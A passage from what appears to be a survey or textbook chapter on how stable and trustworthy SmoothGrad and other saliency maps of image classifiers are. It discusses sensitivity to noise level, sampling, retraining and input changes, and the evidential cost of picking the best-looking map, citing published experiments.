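A user can separate sampling error from the effect of σ by computing the map twice at the same noise level with fresh random numbers. Any difference between the two is sampling error. If maps at 5% and 10% noise differ by much more than that, extra samples will not remove the difference. In the example, the entry for pixel 2 settles at 1.21 in one map and 0.27 in the other. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye how many samples were enough. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* instead draws samples until the estimates change by no more than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average.

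## How stable the maps are in experiments

A saliency map depends on the method's settings, the image and the trained network. Researchers have tested its stability by changing one of these at a time and comparing the maps before and after. For ordinary image classifiers, the raw gradient map changes a lot when the image changes slightly or the network is retrained. Smoothing makes the map more stable in both cases, but two networks trained in the same way still give quite different SmoothGrad maps. Smoothing also adds settings, and the map is sensitive to those too.

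### Measuring how alike two maps are

Most of these experiments use one or both of two similarity scores. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order in which a map puts the pixels. To compute it, sort the pixels of each map from the highest value to the lowest, note each pixel's place in both lists, and correlate the places. The result is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ pixels and no ties, it is

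$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two places of pixel $i$. In the three-pixel example, the signed gradient (3, −2, 0.5) puts pixel 3 above pixel 2, while the absolute values (3, 2, 0.5) put it below. Two pixels move by one place each, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Dropping the signs was enough to halve the score.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality, and its purpose is to score how alike two pictures look. It compares them one small window at a time:

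$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2s_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average brightness of the window in the two maps, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the variances, $s_{ab}$ is the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

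Both scores can mislead. Rank correlation gives each of the thousands of nearly black pixels as much weight as each bright one, although a viewer can't see how the dark ones rank. SSIM gives the maximum score of 1 to any window that is blank in both maps, so two maps with large empty areas can score high even if their bright spots are in different places.

### Changing the settings

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the most direct test of the settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but were trained adversarially, which means that an algorithm keeps altering the training images slightly to cause errors, and the network also learns to classify the altered images. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive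 to small pixel changes but also less accurate. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69% to 51%, and ResNet-50's from 76% to 56%.

In one experiment they fixed the noise level at 0.15 and varied the number of samples. They compared SmoothGrad maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 samples with a reference map from 50 samples. They also scored how accurately each map located the main object in the photograph, and recorded how much each image's score varied with the number of samples.

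| Classifier | Similarity to the 50-sample map (SSIM) | Average localization score | Standard deviation for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 differed most on one photograph, for which the SSIM was 0.36 with the ordinary network and 0.92 with the adversarially trained one.

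Because the noise level did not change, the differences between the five maps of an image are random error, most of it in the map with the fewest samples. Bansal and colleagues note that the maps can look stable from 50 samples on, but the pixel values are not. Fifty samples may be enough for a general impression, but they are too few for comparing individual pixels in an ordinary network.

The standard deviation of a single image's localization score is 50% and 43% of the average score for the two ordinary networks, and 19% and 24% for the adversarially trained ones. (The paper gives 51% and 31% when it pools SmoothGrad with three methods that do not average gradients.) This variation barely shows in the dataset-wide averages that researchers usually publish, because the average can stay the same when more samples raise the score for half the images and lower it for the other half. A good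 average benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the map for a particular image is reliable.

In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied the noise level, comparing a reference map at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The average rank correlation was 2.5 times as high for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the ordinary network's average was at most 0.4, which is low for changes that stay close to the customary range of 10% to 20% noise. In the example they display, the ordinary ResNet-50's map became noisier as σ increased, despite the method's name, and only the adversarially trained network's map became smoother.

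Some of this is probably sampling error again, since the experiment kept SmoothGrad's default number of samples even at the heavier noise levels. With too few samples, one would expect the map to get noisier as σ rises. The 0.4 therefore combines the effect of the noise level with sampling error, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Each noise level σ blurs the score differently, so a map's sensitivity to σ is a reason to report σ next to the map and justify the choice, but is not in itself evidence that the method has failed. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, hold that σ "ideally, should not change" the map.

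Methods that use no gradients are also unstable. LIME hides random regions of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. When Bansal and colleagues changed only LIME's random seed, the SSIM between the maps was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. They also tested maps made by sliding a grey patch over the image and recording how the output changes. When they varied the patch size, the SSIM was 0.62 for GoogLeNet and 0.82 for ResNet-50. Adversarial training did not reliably help there, probably because it protects a network against small changes to pixels but not against the loss of whole regions.

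Bansal and colleagues also compared the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the raw gradient map of the adversarially trained one. As they increased the number of samples from 0 (the raw map) to 800, the average SSIM between the two rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation, an older method that cleans up gradients by letting only positive values through on the way back to the pixels, raised the SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377. They conclude that cleaning up maps can mislead viewers into thinking that two quite different networks work alike.

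The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Removing random speckle should make a map more similar to almost any map that has some structure, because speckle resembles nothing. A useful control would be to measure the similarity to a map unrelated to the network, such as an edge drawing of the photograph. If that rose by the same factor, the increase would reflect the removal of speckle rather than anything about the two networks. The two networks may also share broad trends that fine fluctuations hide in one of them. Even after the increase, the SSIM is only about a third. It still follows that similar maps are poor evidence of similar networks.

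### Changing the image

A user who photographs the same dog twice would expect two similar maps. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) says that people value robustness because they expect the factors that matter to be similar when two inputs are close.

Raw maps of ordinary networks do not meet this standard when the changes are random. Bansal and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.1 to each of their photographs and compared the raw gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary average must have been below 0.03, so the order of the pixels in one map gave practically no information about their order in the other. SmoothGrad averages gradients at similarly noisy copies, and if those gradients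 have so little in common, it makes sense that it needs hundreds of them to produce a stable map.

The adversarially trained networks also had raw, unsmoothed maps with visible outlines, for instance of a goblet. This counts against the idea that speckle is an unavoidable product of taking gradients. The speckle comes from the function that ordinary training produces. The clearer maps don't help explain an ordinary network, however, because they belong to different and less accurate classifiers.

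Deliberate changes can do more damage than random ones. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes too small to see can drastically alter a map without changing the prediction. An attacker can search for such a change by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that alters the map most, keeping the total change below what a person would notice and discarding any step that changes the predicted class. Galinkin points out that a company that doesn't want to remove the bias from its model could use such manipulation to supply explanations with whatever properties it likes.

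Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) put the cause in the title of their paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The geometry in question is the curvature of the network's output. If the image moves by a small amount $\delta$, then to a first approximation

$$\text{change in score} \approx \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{change in map} \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient bends. An attacker wants a $\delta$ for which $H\delta$ is large while $\nabla S(x)\cdot\delta$ is close to zero. With 150,528 numbers to adjust and only one score to hold steady, there is plenty of room to find one, provided the curvature is large. (In a ReLU network, all the bending happens at the kinks.)

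The ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has very high curvature. At $x = 0$ its derivative is 10. Increasing $x$ by 0.0016, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, reduces the derivative to 0 but raises the score by only 0.01.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) examined shifting the input by a constant without changing the output. Suppose one engineer codes black as 0 and white as 1, and another codes black as −1 and white as 0. The second engineer can adjust the constants in the network's first layer so that both networks give the same score to every photograph. In the three-pixel example, the shift turns the image (0.2, 0.9, 0) into (−0.8, −0.1, −1), and the constant at the end of the score goes from 2 to 3.5.

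| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, either coding | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × brightness, black = 0 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient × brightness, black = −1 | −2.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The gradient stays the same, and so does SmoothGrad, because adding noise to a shifted image is the same as shifting a noisy one. But in the product of gradient and brightness, pixel 1 goes from evidence for the class to evidence against it, and pixel 2 goes from the largest value to the smallest.

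Both rows of products are correct. They sum to −1.2 and −2.7, which are the differences between this image's score and the scores of an all-black and an all-white image. Moving the zero point changed the comparison image from black to white. The map depends on this choice, which most users do not know they are making. Integrated gradients behaves the same way if the user leaves the baseline at zero, but it gives the same map as before if the user shifts the baseline along with the image.

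### Why smoothing helps, and where the guarantee runs out

The SmoothGrad map of an image is an average of gradients over a cloud of noisy copies. The clouds of two similar images overlap, and the gradients in the overlap go into both averages, so only the parts that do not overlap can make the maps differ. If two images lie a distance of 0.1 apart, their clouds overlap by 32% at σ = 0.05, by 62% at σ = 0.1 and by 80% at σ = 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues use this kind of comparison to prove their robustness theorem, whose bound is proportional to $G/\sigma$, where $G$ is again the largest size the gradient can reach.

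In the two-pixel example from the last section, brightening pixel 2 by 0.08 moves it from the steepest point of its wave to the crest. Its raw gradient falls from 2 to 0 while pixel 1's stays at 0.5, so the top-ranked pixel in the raw map changes from pixel 2 to pixel 1. At 10% noise, pixel 2's entry falls from 0.27 to 0, and pixel 1 ranks first before and after the change.

The theorem does not guarantee stable maps under the invisible changes that Ghorbani and colleagues had in mind. It contains no term for the number of pixels, but it measures distance over the whole image, so tiny changes to many pixels add up. Changing each of 150,528 values by one brightness step is invisible, yet it moves the image by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$. At 10% noise, two clouds that far apart hardly overlap. The bound then allows the map to change by more than seven times $G$, which rules nothing out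 because two maps can never differ by more than twice $G$. Smoothing may still help against invisible changes, because it removes the fast ripples that make the gradient easy to manipulate, but this has to be tested on each network.

Agarwal and colleagues tested robustness on their three non-image datasets. They made ten neighbours of each data point by adding a little noise, computed explanations for all of them, and recorded the largest difference from the original explanation. For SmoothGrad, this difference came close to zero with about 200 samples. On the bankruptcy data, explanations became robust with fewer samples when there was less smoothing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the expected map and leaves out sampling error. In this experiment, sampling error shrank with fewer samples when the noise was light. With a fixed number of samples, increasing σ may therefore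 make the map less stable.

### Training the network again

Training starts from random weights and takes the training images in random order, so two runs of the same code produce different networks. Their accuracy is nearly the same, and ideally their saliency maps would be too.

In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained ensembles of 30 networks that differed only in this randomness. Their main dataset was Imagenette, a selection of ten easy ImageNet classes, on which all 30 ResNet18 networks reached between 87% and 89% accuracy. For each image, they averaged the 30 maps and computed the standard deviation of every pixel across them. They then divided the overall size of the average map by that of the standard deviations to get a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the part the networks share is as large as the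 part that varies between them.

For raw gradients, the average ratio was 0.59, so the varying part was about 70% larger than the shared one. At that ratio, the maps of two such networks would have a cosine similarity of roughly $0.59^2/(1+0.59^2) \approx 0.26$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from overall brightness. In some hand-picked cases, such as a photograph of a golf ball, the bright area in one network's map barely overlapped the bright area in the average map.

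Random starting weights are only one cause of unstable maps. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and randomized only the order of the training images, the ratio rose from 0.69 to just 0.83. Wider networks had steadier maps, and deeper networks had less steady ones. In small test networks, the ratio dropped sharply as soon as they added ReLU units or another nonlinear step. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function in a larger network made no real difference, so the kinks in the ReLU alone do not explain the instability.

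They applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, so the fair comparison is with integrated gradients alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, smoothing raised the ratio from 0.74 to 0.79 for ResNet18 and from 0.74 to 0.88 for the deeper ResNet101. On Imagenette, the ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.68 for ResNet18 and from 0.58 to 0.47 for ResNet101. The smoothed figures come from only 50 images each, so the small differences mean little, but smoothing did not consistently raise the ratio. Only Grad-CAM at the last layers of the network regularly had a ratio above 1, and its maps are much coarser.

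Averaging the maps over networks did work. The mean map of 30 networks has a signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times that of a single map, but it takes 30 times as much training and no longer explains any one network.

In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) also varied the training data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images, with and without smoothing (σ = 0.15, 100 samples). They repeated the comparison with networks that differed in training procedure or architecture, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. They measured similarity with SSIM and with the overlap between the 500 most salient pixels in each map, calculated as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either set.

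| What differs between the two networks | SSIM, raw | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap of top 500, raw | Overlap of top 500, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training procedure | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture: ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Architecture: Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

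Smoothing roughly doubles the overlap, and more than doubles it in two of the rows. In the top row, the overlap rises from 0.061 to 0.122, which means that the maps share about 57 of their 500 brightest pixels without smoothing and about 109 with it. Chance would give about 5. The smoothed maps therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but nearly four out of five of the brightest pixels in one network's map are still not among the brightest in the other's.

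The same experiment shows that SSIM can overstate a map's stability. For Grad-CAM, the SSIM between the two networks was 0.87 without smoothing, but the overlap of the top 500 pixels was 0.11, lower than for SmoothGrad.

Ye and Farnia also prove bounds. They define the stability error of a map as the most it can be expected to change, relative to the average map over all training sets, when someone replaces a single training image. Their bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for the raw map multiplied by

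$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{p},$$

where $K$ depends on the network's weights and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the training loss and the learning rate. Doubling the noise level therefore at best halves the bound. For the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw map they prove a bound proportional to σ, so doubling the noise level doubles it. Experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 agreed with both directions: as σ went up, the maps of two networks moved closer together, and each moved further from its own raw map.

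Part of the first trend results from how they measured closeness, which was the plain distance between two maps. Averaging gradients that point in different directions gives smaller numbers, and two faint maps are close together just because both are faint. The overlap of the top 500 pixels does not depend on how faint the maps are, so it is better evidence that smoothing makes the maps more stable.

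Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" in their title to mean closeness to the raw gradient map, so the raw map has perfect fidelity by definition. It may still not be the most faithful map. If the speckle is irrelevant fluctuation, which remains an open question, moving away from the raw map is an improvement.

Their advice on when to smooth is still sensible. Someone who wants to know why a particular network misread an image should smooth lightly, because the quirks of that network may be the answer. Someone who uses a network to learn about the world should smooth more and care about stability. Woerl and colleagues have this second kind of user in mind, such as a medical researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to find out which features predict the course of a disease. If the features in the map change with the random seed, they at least partly reflect the training run. For someone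 debugging one network, this variation need not be a fault, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and then their maps should differ.

### Whether a robust map is a faithful one

Neither robustness nor faithfulness implies the other, so a map's robustness is not evidence that it is faithful, even though robustness is much easier to measure.

A program that draws the same grey disc for every image and network is a more extreme case than the Sobel filter. It passes every test in this section with an SSIM of 1, but the disc carries no information about the image or the network.

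The opposite failure occurs with a two-pixel image and the class score $S(x) = 2\max(x_1, x_2)$, which depends only on the brighter pixel. The gradient is (2, 0) at the image (0.50, 0.49) and (0, 2) at (0.49, 0.50). The two images look the same and both have a score of 1, but their raw maps highlight different pixels. Both maps are correct, because for changes smaller than 0.01, the score depends on pixel 1 alone in the first image and on pixel 2 alone in the second. SmoothGrad at 10% noise gives about (1.06, 0.94) and (0.94, 1.06). These maps are far more robust, and they are a reasonable summary if the user cares about brightening a pixel by 0.1, but they no longer show that the network responds to only one pixel at a time.

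A real network could easily contain such a mechanism. For example, it could recognise a horse either by the animal or by a photographer's tag in the corner, whichever gives the stronger signal. Some images will be near the point where the network switches between the two, and a faithful map has to shift abruptly from one to the other at that point.

The best opposing argument comes from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is about language models, not saliency maps, and argues that a robust interpretation should help to uncover a causally faithful one. Its example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that controls this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the system is biased,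 or to male people, in which case it isn't. Both accounts fit all the data. If the researcher then tries sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors, one account fails, and the one that still fits is better supported as a description of what the neuron does. The paper adds that an account that changes from one run to the next may reflect noise instead of the model's reasoning.

This is a good argument, but for a different kind of robustness. In the translation example, a claim has to stay true when the inputs change, and it could turn out to be false. The experiments on saliency maps test whether the picture stays the same, and the grey disc always passes that test. Lee and colleagues are also more careful in their text than in their section heading, where they write that robust explanations yield faithfulness. They call reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient" for acting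 on an interpretation, and they concede that both accounts of the neuron can be reproducible and that only their different predictions on new inputs decide between them.

Their argument does carry over in one respect, because an unstable map is sometimes plainly wrong. If two SmoothGrad maps differ noticeably although only the random numbers changed, at least one of them is inaccurate, however complex the network is. In the other comparisons, a difference does not by itself show that either map is wrong. After a change of σ or a new training run, the two maps describe different functions. After a small change to the image, the map may have changed because the gradient fluctuates for no good reason or because the network has switched to other evidence, and the size of the difference does not show which. To find out, the user has to alter the pixels that only one of the two maps marks as important,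 by an amount that matters for the question at hand, and check whether the score responds in one image and not in the other.

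## Choosing the map that looks best

Users commonly choose the noise level of a SmoothGrad map by trying a few levels and keeping the map that looks best, or by copying a level that somebody else liked. A map tends to look best when it marks what the viewer already expected the network to use. Trying more maps makes it more likely that one will match this expectation by chance, so a match is weaker evidence about the network.

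### Where 10% to 20% comes from

Smilkov and colleagues arranged maps for five ImageNet photographs of gazelles in a grid, with one photograph per row and the noise level rising from 0% across the columns. They judged that 10% to 20% noise balanced the sharpness of the map with the structure of the original image. They wrote that evaluating a map quantitatively was an unsolved problem because no ground truth existed, so they compared the maps by eye, as earlier papers had done. They also reported that this range worked well for Inception v3, the classifier they used, but that the ideal level depends on the image.

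Keeping the structure of the original image is a comparison between the map and the photograph. The network does not come into it.

Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with other methods on two criteria. The first was visual coherence, for example when a map highlights only the object of interest. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the raw gradient or integrated gradients. The second was discriminativity. If a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. To compare the maps for two classes, they scaled both to the same range, subtracted one from the other and coloured the difference.

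Discriminativity is a more demanding criterion than coherence. An edge filter would fail it because it produces the same picture for both classes. A program that found the main object in a photograph and coloured it in would score perfectly on coherence without using the classifier. Both criteria assume that the classifier recognises a monkey from the animal itself. If it used the foliage instead, a correct map would score badly.

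This was reasonable for a paper that introduced a method and was open about how it judged the results, but other researchers then adopted the noise range as a default. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, from October 2025, colours the pixels of a training image by how strongly they influence the network's treatment of a particular test image, and applies SmoothGrad to make these heatmaps "more visually appealing". It shows 20 versions of each map for one pair of images, using five noise levels from 0% to 50% and four sample sizes from 1 to 100. It bases its choice of 5% to 20% noise on these pictures and on the advice in the SmoothGrad paper.

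The same paper also includes a test that does not rely on visual judgment. It uses pairs of small photographs, each with a training image and a test image. The procedure keeps the 20% of the training image's pixels that the map ranks highest, replaces the rest with the dataset's average, and trains the network for one more step on the result. The error measure on the test image was 0.16 lower than after the same step with randomly kept pixels (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.21). This is good evidence that the maps carry information, but the test used 5% noise throughout, so it can't show whether 5% is better than any other level.

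### The argument against choosing by eye

The case against this habit has three premises and a conclusion:

- One model yields several different maps of the same image.
- Nobody knows which of them is correct.
- The user keeps the map that best fits an expectation.
- So the fit between the chosen map and the expectation is weak evidence about the model.

The differences between maps are well established. Changing the noise level can reverse the order of two pixels, and Bansal and colleagues found little agreement between an ordinary network's maps at different noise levels. Noise is only one of the settings. Five noise levels, with or without signs and with or without multiplication by the image, produce 20 maps. But two maps can differ in most of their pixels and still both lie mainly on the gazelle. Both then support the claim that the network looks at the gazelle, so there are fewer different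 conclusions than maps.

There is normally no correct map to compare against for an ordinary network and photograph, but there are exceptions. Researchers can plant a cue in the training images, such as a coloured square that appears only with one class, and check that the network has come to depend on it. They then know roughly what a correct map should show. A user can also test a claim about particular pixels by altering them. Such evidence does not come from the choice of map, so the argument does not apply to it.

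Whether users prefer the map that fits their expectation depends on what they want. Judging maps by visual coherence favors that map, at least for users who expect the network to use the object. An engineer looking for a fault may instead be pleased with a map that highlights a watermark in the corner. The engineer's expectation is different, but choosing a map to fit it has the same effect on the evidence.

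### What the choice costs

Suppose a map at any one noise level marks the object with probability 0.6 if the model relies on the object, and with probability 0.2 if the model relies on something else. These invented figures describe a map that is informative but far from perfect. A user fixes the noise level in advance, makes one map and sees the object marked. This result is $0.6/0.2 = 3$ times as likely if the model relies on the object as if it doesn't. The user should multiply their prior odds by this likelihood ratio, so if they started at even odds, they should now be 75% confident that the model relies on the object.

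Now suppose that the user makes $k$ maps and shows one that marks the object if there is one. If the maps are independent, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.4^k}{1 - 0.8^k},$$

because 0.4 and 0.8 are the probabilities that a single map fails to mark the object.

| Maps tried | Chance of finding one that marks the object, if the model relies on it | The same, if the model does not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
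|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.360 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.488 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.672 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.832 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.01 | 50% |

If a model ignores the object, a user who tries eight maps still has about a five-in-six chance of finding one that marks it. Choosing the map that looks best therefore gives almost no evidence that the model uses the object, even though each of the eight maps was informative by itself.

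Most of the lost evidence is in the maps the user discarded. If the user shows all eight and $h$ of them mark the object, the likelihood ratio is $3^h \times 0.5^{8-h}$. For five out of eight, this is about 30 to one in favour of the model's relying on the object. For two out of eight, it is $9/64$, or about seven to one against. In the second case, a reader who sees only the nicer of the two successful maps, and doesn't know about the other attempts, would take it as three to one in favour, even though the full set is strong evidence against.

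Real maps at neighbouring noise levels are not independent. The blurred class score is almost the same function at 10% noise as at 12%, so the two maps will usually agree, and making both counts as fewer than two independent tries. If all eight maps always agree, the user has in effect made one map and the ratio stays at 3. If they all agree half of the time and are independent otherwise, the ratio is $0.800/0.516 \approx 1.5$, about what four or five independent maps would give. Sliding the noise from 10% to 20% in small steps therefore does less damage than trying 0%, 10% and 50%, and probably much less than switching between methods.

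The result also depends on how good the maps are. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a single map has a likelihood ratio of 9, and choosing the best of eight independent maps reduces it to 1.8. Better maps start with more evidence and still have more left after the selection.

An engineer who hopes to find a fault has the same problem. Suppose every map marks either the object or the background, so that a map marks the background with probability 0.8 when the model ignores the object and 0.4 when it doesn't. If the engineer chooses one map in advance and it marks the background, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of a fault. If the engineer tries eight maps, the chance that at least one marks the background is at least 98% whether or not the model ignores the object, and the ratio drops to 1.02.

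Using 10% noise for every image avoids this kind of selection, since there is only one map per image. But choosing that level by eye can still favor a less informative one. Suppose that maps at one noise level mark the object with the probabilities used above, 0.6 if the network relies on the object and 0.2 if it does not, and that maps at another level do so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Someone who compares the two on a network that does rely on objects will prefer the second, because 80% of its maps look right, compared with 60% for the first. Yet the second level's likelihood ratio is only $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.3$, compared with 3 for the first. Discovering this requires maps of a network that does not rely on the object, which a grid of good-looking gazelle maps does not include.

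### When the model relies on the background

The standard example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. It labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A correct map of that prediction highlights the snow, not the dog.

Judged by visual coherence, this map is about as bad as a map can be. A user who chooses by eye would probably blame the noise level and try another. On the invented figures above, eight independent tries would produce at least one map of the dog five times out of six. The user would then conclude, in the case where an explanation was most needed, that the classifier relies on the dog.

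Smoothing might even exaggerate the dog's importance at every noise level. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad improved the maps most when the object stood against a uniform background, and they suggested that noise might affect a network's sensitivity to some textures more than to others. If noise suppresses the gradient more in plain areas such as snow than in fur, smoothed maps will tend to highlight the animal whatever the classifier uses. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the error is systematic and trying more noise levels would not expose it.

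In the husky study, the explanations helped people notice the problem. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and lists this one among those in which the maps made participants more likely to report that a model relied on a bias. The explanations in the husky study came from LIME, which does not use gradients. More importantly, Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built the flaw into the model, so they knew what a correct explanation should look like and had no reason to discard one that showed snow.

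A map can also mark the object correctly and still mislead the user. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learns to tell sheep from cows from photographs in which every sheep comes with a red square in the bottom right corner. The network learns to treat the square as the sign of a sheep, so it often labels sheep as cows in the test photographs, which have no square. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these mistakes, mainly highlights the sheep. It can't highlight the square because the test image doesn't contain one, and no choice of noise level would change that. A user who sees the sheep highlighted would have no reason to suspect that the network depends on something else. The square did show up in maps of the most influential training images.

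Users of real networks usually don't know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues state their conclusion about this in the title of a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Müller summarises two of the group's experiments, in which participants decided whether to recommend a model for sale. Those who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased model, but they did not fully reject it. The maps made people's evaluations more realistic when a model relied on a spurious correlation, but not when it had learned from wrong labels or had some of its weights reset. In those two cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

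Users also can't identify some cues from a map because the cues are spread across the image. If all the training photographs of one class had a slightly blurred background, for example, highlights scattered over the background would look just like the speckle that users smooth away.

### How people read and rate the maps

The studies in Müller's review measured what people could do with saliency maps, not just whether they liked them. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared performance with and without a map. Performance improved with a map in 55% of those 47, worsened in 30% and did not change in 70%. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, for instance for different kinds of image. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a model's faults or biases, and rarely helped people classify the images themselves. About a fifth of the 68 studies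 used SmoothGrad, while more than half used Grad-CAM, so the review is about saliency maps in general.

Several biases can affect people who choose a saliency map by eye. When a map highlights informative areas, people tend to infer that the model's answer is correct. Maps can make people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate, and in one medical study they led experts to see disease in normal images. In another study, well-placed and easily interpreted maps led participants to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

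One study used captioned images and a known cue. Participants had to judge from the maps whether the model had used the picture or the caption, and in some cases they could not tell. Developers reported in interviews that maps help them find faults, but Müller notes a risk of confirmation bias, because developers who find one apparent problem in a few examples may stop looking for others.

Researchers also sometimes draw conclusions from saliency maps without testing them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how people use the maps to explain agents that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. It drew on a pool of 90 papers and collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 of them. All 46 equated bright areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence, and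 none of those three were among the 21 claims based on gradient maps. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then watched the maps of agents at play, formed three such interpretations and tested them by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, one agent's map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim through such tunnels. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, the brightness depended on the gap's position, and it did not follow the gap even when they moved the ball and paddle by the same amount.

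In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected different amounts of reward, often because it died early, but the score's brightness over time hardly changed. The agent's behaviour depended on the score, but the map did not show which changes to the score would harm the agent.

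The remaining test bears most directly on judgements made by eye. Watching the maps of Amidar, the researchers had the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at best a weak relation between distance and brightness, and its direction differed from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away themselves, the correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.04.

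These experiments show how easily researchers can form a convincing explanation from a map, which Atrey and colleagues attribute partly to researchers' expectations about which objects an agent must have learned to recognise. The experiments don't show that any of the 46 claims from earlier papers is false. They cover one agent in each of two games, and moving the bricks can create positions that an agent has rarely encountered.

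Asking viewers to rate the maps does not avoid the problem. Bhusal and Alam recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated raw gradient maps of 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and half from CIFAR-10. Each image had three maps, one from an ordinary network, one from an adversarially trained network, and one from an adversarially trained network with a layer that smooths its internal signals. The students did not know which network had produced which map. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether, based on the map, they trusted the classification.

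| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Deletion-test score of the maps, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
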